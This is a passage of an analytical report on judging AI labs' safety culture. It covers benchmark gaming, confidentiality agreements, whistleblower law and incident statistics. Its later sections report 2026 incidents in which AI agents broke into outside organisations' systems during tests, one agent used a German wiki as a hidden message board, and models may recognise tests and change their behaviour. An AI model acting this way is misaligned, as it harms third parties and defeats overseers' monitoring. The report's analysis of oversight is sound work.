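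Singh and colleagues also found that labs could train for the leaderboard. They trained models on varying amounts of data from Chatbot Arena and tested them on similar questions. Increasing the share of this data from zero to 70% raised the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, but performance on the other tasks they checked improved little.

### A benchmark as a company's own pass mark

In its August 2025 framework, xAI made a public benchmark called MASK part of its rule for releasing models. MASK compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. To meet xAI's standard for loss-of-control risk, a model had to be dishonest less than half the time on the benchmark.

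*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". That claim may go too far, because a model that lies under pressure could also be harder to control. The low pass mark is a bigger problem, since even a model that often lies could meet it.

Labs can also improve the score with little effort. *The MASK Benchmark* found that adding an instruction to "always be honest" improved honesty by about 12%, although models still lied in many cases. xAI's framework says the company gives its models an instruction of this kind. The instruction may well make a model more honest with ordinary users, which is a legitimate reason to use it. But any lab could write one in a minute, so a better score obtained that way reveals very little about how seriously the lab takes the risk.

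The framework that xAI (2026) adopted in June 2026 mentions "a set of benchmarks" in its section on loss of control but does not name them or give a pass mark. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from that section whether the new standard is stricter than the old one, which they could at least criticise.

### Volkswagen's emissions tests

US regulators used to test diesel cars mainly in laboratories, using driving patterns that manufacturers knew in advance. Volkswagen installed software that recognised when a car was being tested and ran the pollution controls fully only then. Researchers at West Virginia University fitted measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. In results published in 2014, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.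 In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its cars worldwide had such software.

The difference between the Volkswagens and the BMW showed up on an ordinary road but not in the laboratory test. Regulators had measured the right pollutant accurately, but under conditions the company could recognise.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to cheat emissions tests, but an AI model could pass a test in a similar way without anyone at the lab intending it. xAI warned in its 2025 framework that a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour, "intentionally or unintentionally".

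### What raters can do about it

Raters could make it harder for companies to prepare by changing their indicators from year to year or keeping them secret. But changing the indicators makes it harder to follow companies over time. The institute carried over 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition, partly so readers could see which companies had improved. Secrecy makes a grade harder to challenge and leaves a well-meaning company unsure what to fix. Test questions are also hard to keep secret. Singh and colleagues point out that developers who run their own models for Chatbot Arena can collect every question the site sends them. A rater who tests a model on its developer's servers may therefore be able to use a secret question only once.

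The Index's reviewers each decide how to weight the indicators, so a company cannot calculate which one would raise its grade with the least effort. But another panel might weigh the same evidence differently, and outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

Better indicators would be ones where the easiest way to raise the score is to make a real improvement. Ren and colleagues recommend designing safety benchmarks on which more capable models do not automatically do better, and reporting how closely scores correlate with capability. Someone has to keep repeating that work, because a benchmark that measures something distinct in one generation of models may mostly track capability in the next. For leaderboards, Singh and colleagues propose permanently publishing every score and limiting how many versions a developer can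 test at once, for example to three. Developers would then have less freedom to experiment in private and might test less on the leaderboard.

Good indicators of culture are harder to find. The institute's example of best practice is an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. A company could reach 70% honestly by treating staff who raise concerns well, but managers could also hint at the answer they want. The result would be more credible if an outside organisation ran the survey and published the result whatever it was.

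An auditor can compare a company's documents with its internal records, which is the most direct way to find out whether a policy affects decisions. But audits take time and money, and the company has to open confidential records to an auditor who may depend on it for income. The Index's reviewers found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, and they thought payments from developers limited the independence of outside testers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. An audit that checks only whether staff filled in the right forms also gives the safety team one more measured task.

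Holmström and Milgrom's model suggests lowering the reward for a good score. Investors and customers could ask further questions about a grade instead of basing a decision on it alone. Companies would then have less reason to divert effort towards the grade, but they would also feel less of the pressure the Index is meant to create.

### When gaming helps

The Future of Life Institute tells companies how to improve their scores "with relatively modest effort". It advises Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, for example, to establish and publicise a whistleblowing policy. A company might do this only for the grade, but its staff would still gain a channel for raising concerns and a published promise to cite if managers retaliated. Lawyers would do most of the work, so it need not take testers away from investigating odd results.

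The survey may have a similar effect. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reported that five leading companies took part in the previous edition and described this as a first. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies. He has an interest in believing this. Outsiders cannot observe those discussions, but they can read the companies' survey answers, which the institute publishes in full.

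If all nine companies published a good whistleblowing policy to improve their grades, their staff would probably be better protected, but outsiders could no longer use the indicator to tell the companies apart.

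## Confidentiality agreements and what staff may say

Employees know far more about a lab's safety culture than any outside rater does. They attend release meetings and see which colleagues raise concerns and how managers then treat those colleagues. Outsiders could learn a lot by asking them, but employees have usually signed contracts that limit what they can say, and someone who breaks such a contract can lose her savings or her next job.

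### Four kinds of restriction

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids sharing confidential information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even if the criticism is true and reveals no secret. Some agreements also forbid signers from mentioning that the agreement exists. A company can back up any of these by threatening to cancel vested equity, meaning shares or similar rights that an employee has already earned. At a fast-growing private company, this equity may be most of an employee's wealth.

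Suppose the tester in the invented release meeting never got her two weeks and resigned. If a journalist then called her, each restriction would affect the call differently.

| Restriction | Effect on the call |
|---|---|
| Non-disclosure | She can't describe the odd result or the release plan |
| Non-disparagement | She can't call the company reckless, even on the basis of public facts |
| Secrecy about the agreement | She can't explain why she has no comment, so the journalist may assume she has no complaint |
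| Threat to vested equity | She avoids the call altogether, since one careless sentence could cost her most of her savings |

Journalists often call all four restrictions NDAs. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, for example, is about a ban on criticism. But an ordinary NDA has legitimate uses, and the other three are much harder to justify.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

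OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever left the company in May 2024. Jan Leike and a handful of other safety staff followed, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts. Some of those who left that spring said very little about why.

On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper reported a possible reason in Vox. OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement that combined all four restrictions. It barred them for life from criticising the company, and it barred them from revealing that they had agreed to this. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, refused to sign. He expected this to cost him about $1.7 million, roughly 85% of his family's wealth.

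Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity, including some that Altman had signed. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but outsiders cannot check. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from the ban on criticizing the company, unless the company had also promised not to criticize them. They still had to protect confidential information.

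In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They asked companies to stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risk, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four who still worked there all signed anonymously. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, discusses the letter alongside the fallout from the agreements.

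Like OpenAI, Anthropic had non-disparagement agreements with some former employees. In July 2024 it acknowledged that some departing employees had signed them, and that some of the agreements were unclear about whether they could mention them. It said they could, and that it would not enforce the agreements against anyone who raised safety concerns.

These agreements were especially misleading because they were secret. Before May 2024, an outsider who noticed how rarely OpenAI's former staff criticised it could reasonably have taken this as a good sign, not knowing that the company was threatening their savings.

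### The lifelong ban at Google DeepMind

In October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from Google DeepMind over its military work and publicly criticised the company, although her contract banned her from criticising it for life. Other British employees then checked their contracts and found similar clauses. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), dozens of them joined an internal discussion about the clauses, and nobody has disclosed how many staff they cover.

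The Washington Post reported the dispute on 3 November. According to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), the Post reviewed one contract and interviewed two current employees, who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. This is a small sample, but Google has not denied that the clauses exist. An executive told staff that the company does not enforce the ban against people who have left. Contracts for new hires no longer include the part of the ban that applies after employment, but existing contracts do, and staff are petitioning Google to remove it.

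Google's assurance covers only former staff, so a researcher who wants to criticise the company in public may have to resign first. One of the Post's sources questioned why Google would keep a clause it could not use: "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people." Google may have a more innocent reason, such as legal caution or the trouble of amending many contracts.

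The clause can keep people quiet even if Google never intends to use it. Suppose a former researcher thinks there is a 2% chance that Google would sue her and that a lawsuit would cost her £500,000. Her expected loss from speaking is £10,000, and most of the benefit would go to strangers. She might accept that loss to report something she considers an emergency, but probably not to describe a pattern of small compromises, which is what outsiders most need to hear about to judge a culture.

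She also risks Google changing its position. The executive who gave the assurance may leave, while the contract lasts for life. A court might hold the company to its public statements, but she would have to litigate to find out. Companies do sometimes enforce such agreements. In 2025, Meta obtained an arbitrator's order that stopped a former executive, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir criticizing the company.

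A company's record of never enforcing a clause is weak evidence that the clause is harmless, because the company never has to carry out a threat that deters everyone. Altman's statement that OpenAI had never taken back vested equity is weak evidence for the same reason.

Liguori told Ette Media in *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'* (2026) that people's perception of the boundaries differs from "the real boundaries". Her own case supports this, at least so far. But employees can discover the real boundaries only by taking the risk, and a written release from Google would spare them that. If the company really has no plans to enforce the ban, it would lose little by granting one.

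### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of a July incident in which its AI agents broke into the servers of the software company Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently.

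OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). The company insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It has not published specifics.

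The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni believe that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety or working closely with outsiders. They gave their accounts in social media posts and in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
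| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody gave him details or put the reason in writing |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details first, kept his managers informed and never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive email by accident |

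Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. A company that had invented a pretext would stay vague, but so might one that fired people for a real breach, whether to protect their privacy, prepare for a lawsuit or avoid repeating the sensitive information. The researchers can't easily prove their case, because the messages that would settle it are mostly on OpenAI's systems. The same explanation may not apply to all three people, since the reason Wang reports has nothing to do with outside evaluators.

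The timing of the firings is also ambiguous. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch and two co-authors (2026), points out that Altman had called "employee-like access" for outside evaluators a great idea less than three weeks earlier. The piece supports AI whistleblowers and treats the firings as a sign that OpenAI's actions contradict its words. But closer work with outsiders also gives staff more opportunities to share something they shouldn't, especially while the rules are unsettled. The researchers say in their letter that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation as it went along.

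A similar dispute followed OpenAI's dismissal of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. The company accused him of leaking information, but he said he had only shared a safety document with outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. This second dispute adds to the concern, though outsiders don't know how many employees OpenAI has fired for leaks unrelated to safety.

The firings could discourage staff from speaking, whatever OpenAI's motive was. An employee who talks to outside researchers as part of her job now knows that three colleagues were fired, and she can't find out exactly what they did wrong, so she may say less. OpenAI told its staff in a memo, which it shared with NPR, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Clear written rules on what staff may share with outside evaluators would probably reassure them more, and the researchers asked for such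 rules in their letter. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at the end of October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives also asked Altman to protect whistleblowers.

The letter also contains some evidence in OpenAI's favour. Its writers had just lost their jobs, yet they recalled that until the previous week "we could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". Their grievance makes this praise more credible than it would be from a press office. But the praise also supports their argument that the culture has since got worse, so it shouldn't count for too much.

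### What companies have good reason to keep secret

Labs have good reasons to protect trade secrets and security measures, and a test report that explains how a model helped with dangerous biological work could itself be dangerous. An ordinary nondisclosure agreement can cover all of this.

Most facts about safety culture fall outside these categories. The tester could say which managers refused her two more weeks without revealing the odd result. She could also say whether this happened often, or whether the colleague who complained last year was promoted. None of this would help a bioterrorist, and most of it would be of little use to a competitor.

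A safety concern can also be a trade secret. In September 2026 The Information published an article about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and the security concerns it raised. The three dismissed researchers deny leaking this information. They describe the article as about "supposed new, less monitorable architectures", meaning designs that make it harder to follow a model's reasoning. The public has an interest in knowing whether a leading lab is building models that it can't monitor, but a company would normally want to keep the design of its best model secret. One solution is to let staff tell a regulator or an outside auditor who must also keep the secret.

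The reasons for keeping information confidential do not justify a general ban on criticism. An NDA already covers criticism that reveals confidential information, so a non-disparagement agreement adds a restriction only on criticism that does not. A company might still want one to prevent unfair attacks by a bitter former employee, and many ordinary businesses ask for one in return for severance pay. But these agreements protect a company's reputation by restricting criticism that could help outsiders judge whether that reputation is deserved.

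### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws can override a contract, but they apply only to certain people, subjects and recipients.

| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with authority over the problem |
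| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees, former employees and some contractors | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or public body |
| EU whistleblower directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | People who learn of a breach through their work, including former staff and contractors | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or the authorities, and the public under certain conditions |
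| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from May 2025 | Employees, former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Federal authorities, Congress or the company |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) forbids developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from making these reports, and from punishing those who make them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what the developer is doing about the report.

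The tester would count as a covered employee, but her concern might not qualify. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. She would need reasonable cause to believe that her company's activities posed a specific and substantial danger of this kind. She has only an odd result and a request for time to understand it. If managers often refuse such requests, the company has a poor safety culture, but she may never have enough evidence about any single case to make a protected report. These provisions would not cover an engineer on the product team who saw the same meeting, though California's general law protects employees who report illegal conduct.

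New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI law that takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety policies and report incidents. It has no whistleblower protections, so staff in New York must rely on the state's general law.

The EU rules go furthest in allowing people to speak publicly. They protect someone who goes to the press if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report, or if she reasonably believes the danger is imminent or that an official report would bring retaliation. She can't sign these rights away. However, the rules protect her only if she is reporting a breach of the AI Act, and a company can have a poor safety culture without breaching the Act.

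DeepMind's British staff rely on UK law, which voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure. Radar Digital points out that this protection has specific legal requirements and does not cover all public criticism. An employee would therefore need a lawyer to tell her whether her concern qualified or the confidentiality clause still applied to it.

The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with support from both parties, comes closest to covering safety culture because it covers reports of a company's failure to respond properly to a danger. Staff could not waive their rights under the bill by signing an NDA, and anyone who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay.

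None of the American laws in the table protects an employee who talks to a journalist, a customer or an investor. These outsiders benefit only if an official who receives a report acts on it or publishes something. They may never learn that an employee made a report.

### Who speaks and who stays silent

Staff who speak publicly are a self-selected group. They tend to have stronger views than their colleagues, enough savings to take the risk, or a job elsewhere, and some have a grievance. Liguori had worked on energy and sustainability, so much of what she knows about Google's military contracts comes from taking part in employee activism there. Contented employees rarely make the news, though Platformer observed in 2024 that most of OpenAI's staff seemed content and that many people still wanted to work there. Employees who praise their company are self-selected too, since they risk little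 and may own shares in it.

Counting critics can therefore be misleading. Suppose 100 people work on safety at each of two labs. At the first lab, ten have serious concerns and five would say so publicly. At the second, 50 have serious concerns, but only five would speak publicly because of strict contracts. Journalists would find the same number of critics at both labs.

Silence is also hard to interpret when staff risk a penalty for speaking. Suppose ten people at a lab have serious concerns, and each decides independently whether to speak. If each has a 30% chance of speaking, there is only a 3% chance that all ten stay silent, so silence is about 35 times as likely at a lab where nobody has concerns. If contracts reduce each person's chance of speaking to 3%, all ten stay silent 74% of the time, and silence is only about 1.4 times as likely at the lab without concerns. Real decisions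 are not fully independent, because people influence each other. Liguori's resignation led colleagues to read their contracts, while the dismissals at OpenAI may have made people more cautious.

Anonymous surveys should reduce this problem, but their results need careful reading. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reported a survey by Movchan Agency under the headline that 82% of AI workers "stay quiet on safety". The survey question also covered capability and accuracy concerns, and asked whether people had stayed quiet about any of these in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. The 82% would therefore include someone who once let an exaggerated accuracy figure pass for that reason.

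The survey also counted people who had stayed quiet even once. Someone who had a concern in 85 meetings over her career and spoke up 98% of the time would still have an 82% chance of having stayed quiet at least once. She would have a 51% chance of having done so more than once, close to the 54% the survey found. AI workers may well speak up much less often than this, but we cannot tell from the published percentages. "AI workers" could also include many people who have never worked at a frontier lab.

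Of the people who gave reasons for staying quiet, 42% feared being blacklisted by the industry and 40% mentioned losing equity or the chance to earn it. Employees can have both fears without signing a non-disparagement agreement, so removing such clauses would solve only part of the problem.

Some testimony deserves more weight than the rest. Kokotajlo's willingness to give up most of his family's wealth is good evidence that he was sincere, though he could still have been wrong about the risks. Several matching accounts, like those Kahn collected about OpenAI's compute promise, are also more convincing than one.

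Employees can also reduce the risk by speaking as a group. According to NPR, more than a thousand staff of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. The three dismissed researchers put the number from OpenAI at 394. A company can hardly fire that many people at once, so the signatories probably include many who would not have spoken alone. But employees can agree on a letter about the whole industry more easily than on one about their own managers, and outsiders can learn little from the July letter about what happens in any one lab's release meetings.

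## Incident reports and the shortage of outcome data

Outsiders who can't count on a lab's staff to speak freely also have few results by which to judge the lab. Passengers can judge airlines by their results because crashes are public and airlines make tens of millions of flights a year. AI labs have had no catastrophes, and each releases only a few major models a year. Smaller incidents are more common, but outsiders mostly hear about them when somebody chooses to report them.

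### What a clean record shows

Suppose each major release has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, and that what happens with one release doesn't affect the others. The chance that *n* releases all go well is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest risk that a clean record leaves reasonably open, statisticians usually look for the *p* at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

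Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For ten releases, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 30%, but it is rough for such a small number. The exact 95% limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%, so ten clean releases can't rule out a 26% chance of catastrophe with each one. Hardly anyone thinks the risk has been that high, but they base this mainly on what the models could do, not on the clean record. To get the upper limit down to 0.1%, a lab would need about 3,000 clean releases.

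It takes even longer to tell a safe lab from a less safe one. Suppose one lab has a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe each year and another has a 1% chance. The first gets through a year without one 99.9% of the time and the second 99% of the time, so each quiet year favours the safer hypothesis by a ratio of only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. These ratios multiply. To reach 20 to 1, an outsider needs ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99) quiet years, which is 2.996/0.00905, or 331. (A common shortcut divides 3 by the difference between the two risks, 0.009, and gives 333.)

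For a single lab, that would mean waiting more than three centuries. Pooling the nine companies in the AI Safety Index would cut the wait to about 37 years, but the result would describe the industry, not any one lab. A catastrophe would be ten times as likely at the riskier lab, so a single one would offset the evidence from about 250 years without one.

Both calculations assume that the risk stays the same. Labs replace their models within months, so a clean record with last year's models is weak evidence about the safety of next year's.

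### Why more reports can mean a safer company

Near misses, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but did not, happen more often than catastrophes. Outsiders could in principle count those. But a company has to notice an incident before it can report one, and then it has to decide to report it. Here are two invented labs:

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Share the lab detects | 80% | 20% |
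| Incidents detected | 80 | 40 |
| Share of those it reports | 50% | 25% |
| Incidents reported | 40 | 10 |

Suppose Lab A has 100 incidents and reports 40 of them, while Lab B, which monitors less closely and is less open, has 200 and reports 10. Anyone who compares the published counts will think Lab B is four times as safe, although it has twice as many incidents. Trends can mislead in the same way. If Lab B halved its incidents to 100 and matched Lab A's monitoring and openness, its reports would rise from 10 to 40, and newspapers would probably write that it had become more dangerous.

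In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Amy Edmondson (1996) studied eight units in two hospitals and found higher rates of detected drug errors in units whose nurses thought better of their managers and teamwork. She had expected well-led teams to make fewer errors. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey answers, then visited the units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the ranking by detected errors. Edmondson concluded that the higher-rated units were probably more willing to report errors, not more likely to make them.

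The study covered only eight units, and nobody knew how many errors each unit really made. It gives outsiders a reason to distrust low counts, but a high count isn't necessarily good news, since a unit can also report many errors because it makes many.

### What the law makes companies report

Reporting laws take some of the choice away from companies.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public gets |
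|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of model weights, or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke it | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 |
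| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents, under a framework similar to California's | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Yearly reports from that office |
| EU AI Act, with deadlines in the Code of Practice | Serious incidents | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | The European Commission's AI Office | No scheduled publication |

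Illinois has passed a law that covers incident reporting too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California's threshold for reporting incidents is high. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, an official from the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The wording of the act suggests why. Nobody was killed or hurt, so only the clause on deception could plausibly have applied, and that clause also requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A law that covers mainly disasters will produce very few reports, so outsiders will again have to wait for rare events.

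The reports also contain little about culture. Under the state code, which CounselStack reproduces, developers must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. They don't have to report how long they took to notice it or whether anyone had warned managers. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* adds that public-records laws do not apply to the reports, so journalists can't use those laws to obtain them. From 2027 the state will publish information that the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes as anonymised and aggregated. Outsiders will then know slightly more about the industry but will not be able to tell which labs had incidents.

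Companies may tell a regulator more if it keeps the information private. Members of the public, including worried employees and victims, can also file reports through the confidential portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

European law covers more kinds of harm, but it also has gaps. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a German wiki as a message board. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the EU Code sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that the agents' use of the wiki does not clearly count as either. OpenAI did report the incident to the European Commission. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, the Commission confirmed this to journalists but would not say when it had received the report.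 The regulator may therefore have known about the incident before the public did.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026, *Trust but Verify*) defend California's law as a way to generate evidence for later policy, but they say the state still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. In August, OpenAI asked California to amend the law to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November, the state announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

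### What incident databases contain

Several organisations collect AI incidents in public databases, mostly from news coverage. The OECD, a group of mainly rich countries, runs one of them. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) is its entry on a Meta incident from August. The entry's summary is a few sentences long. It names the model and the testing contractor, attributes the incident to a configuration error, and mentions similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The entry also explains why the database counts the event as an incident or hazard. An AI system wrote the summary, and a disclaimer warns readers not to treat it as the official view of the OECD or its members.

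Incident databases compiled from news reports are useful for finding cases and seeing what kinds of harm recur, but they miss incidents that the news doesn't cover. If a company never noticed an incident, or noticed it and kept quiet, there is no article to collect. A famous company also gets more coverage than an obscure one for the same mistake. The entries rarely include the figures needed to calculate an incident rate, such as how many tests a lab ran.

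Aviation has a better source. Pilots and controllers can report near misses confidentially to NASA, which removes names and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database. Readers learn what happened and how, but not at which airline. Frontier labs have no comparable system. The closest thing may be what the companies published about themselves in the summer of 2026.

### The 2026 disclosures

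In each of the main cases, an AI agent under test, or in internal use without the usual safeguards, reached the systems of an organisation that had not agreed to take part. The first public account came from the victim, Hugging Face, whose *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported an intrusion by an autonomous AI system. Hugging Face didn't know which model had powered it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. It looked closer after an internal alert on 19 July, and on 20 July it found evidence that the attackers were its own agents. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, a week had passed before OpenAI knew about the breach. OpenAI (2026) took responsibility on 21 July.

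| Date in 2026 | What became public | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | An AI system of unknown origin had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | The agents were OpenAI's | OpenAI |
| 30 July | Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations | Anthropic |
| 4 August | OpenAI models had gone beyond the limits of tests by two outside evaluators | OpenAI, and the UK AI Security Institute for its own tests |
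| 5 August | A Meta model had entered another company's systems | The Information, a news site; Meta confirmed it |
| Early September | OpenAI agents had used a German wiki as a message board | Reuters; OpenAI confirmed it |
| By 10 September | A fourth Claude case, from January | Anthropic |
| 16 September | Six further cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour by OpenAI models | OpenAI |
| 23 September | An OpenAI agent had reached non-public files on an Australian health statistics site in June | The Australian government |

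Many of the listed cases had the same cause, even though they involved three separate companies. Irregular, a contractor that tests models for several labs, had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. Irregular told Reuters that the Meta case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). One of the two August cases that OpenAI (2026) described came from the same contractor, and so did all four of Anthropic's. Six of the cases therefore came from a single error, which none of the three labs caught when it happened. An outsider who treated them as six independent observations would be badly overconfident.

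An incident rate also depends on which runs are counted in the denominator. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed affected real organisations, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic later searched far more widely, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports one further incident from that search, bringing the total to four. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. Both figures are accurate, but a company that wanted to look safe would quote the second. OpenAI's review has covered "billions" of runs, but the company expects to need months to verify the cases, so outsiders cannot yet calculate a rate for it.

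### What a company's disclosures reveal

An incident shows that something went wrong with a model or a test. Outsiders can learn more about the people in charge from how the company found the problem, whom it told and how quickly.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic watched their customers' use of AI more closely than they watched some of their own tests. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states in a heading that the guardrails OpenAI uses in its products would have detected the attack as unsafe. Anthropic had expanded its monitoring of internal agents that spring, but admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that "what this work missed was evaluations". It had generally checked only a sample of test transcripts, after the fact. In July it had explained that a test built from fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk", since nothing in it is real. The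 idea that such tests are low-risk looks like one of Schein's underlying assumptions, and outsiders learned about it only because the company wrote it down.

The time between discovery and notification is also informative. Anthropic found its first three incidents by 24 July, contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July. OpenAI was slower with the Australian case. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates from documents that a minister tabled in parliament at a senator's request:

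- The agent reached the site on 19 June.
- OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August.
- OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- The government told the public on 23 September, as Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported.

OpenAI waited at least 29 days to tell the organisation whose system its agent had entered, and during that time it called for a stronger law in California. A company can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still be reluctant to follow it before others do, but the episode shows that a company's support for a law is weak evidence of its own habits.

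OpenAI has some excuses, since it was working through an enormous backlog and says it put the most serious cases first. The agency took more than a day to notice the email, and officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. It also isn't certain that the agent broke in. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) used archived copies of the site to show that the site may have directed ordinary visitors to the same data without a login. The agent's activity logs could settle the question, but neither OpenAI nor the government had released them.

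The wiki case is more troubling for OpenAI because the dispute is about whether the company tried to keep an incident quiet, rather than how slowly it disclosed one. Reuters quoted unnamed employees who had known about it for weeks and said executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which is narrower than denying that executives had. Nolan also reports that two members of Congress had asked the company after the Hugging Face attack whether it knew of similar cases, and that one of them said the company had refused to answer. The evidence is still anonymous testimony, but if the employees' account is right, managers decided not to tell the public about a safety problem when doing so would have been embarrassing, which is close to the kind of decision that defines a safety culture.

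Anthropic's account of its incidents changed. On 30 July it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test setup was more at fault than the model, and listed several ways in which they were less serious than OpenAI's. By 31 August it was also describing two alignment problems, including a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Someone who read only the first account would have been less concerned. The second account counts in Anthropic's favour, since nobody outside the company had the transcripts needed to force the correction.

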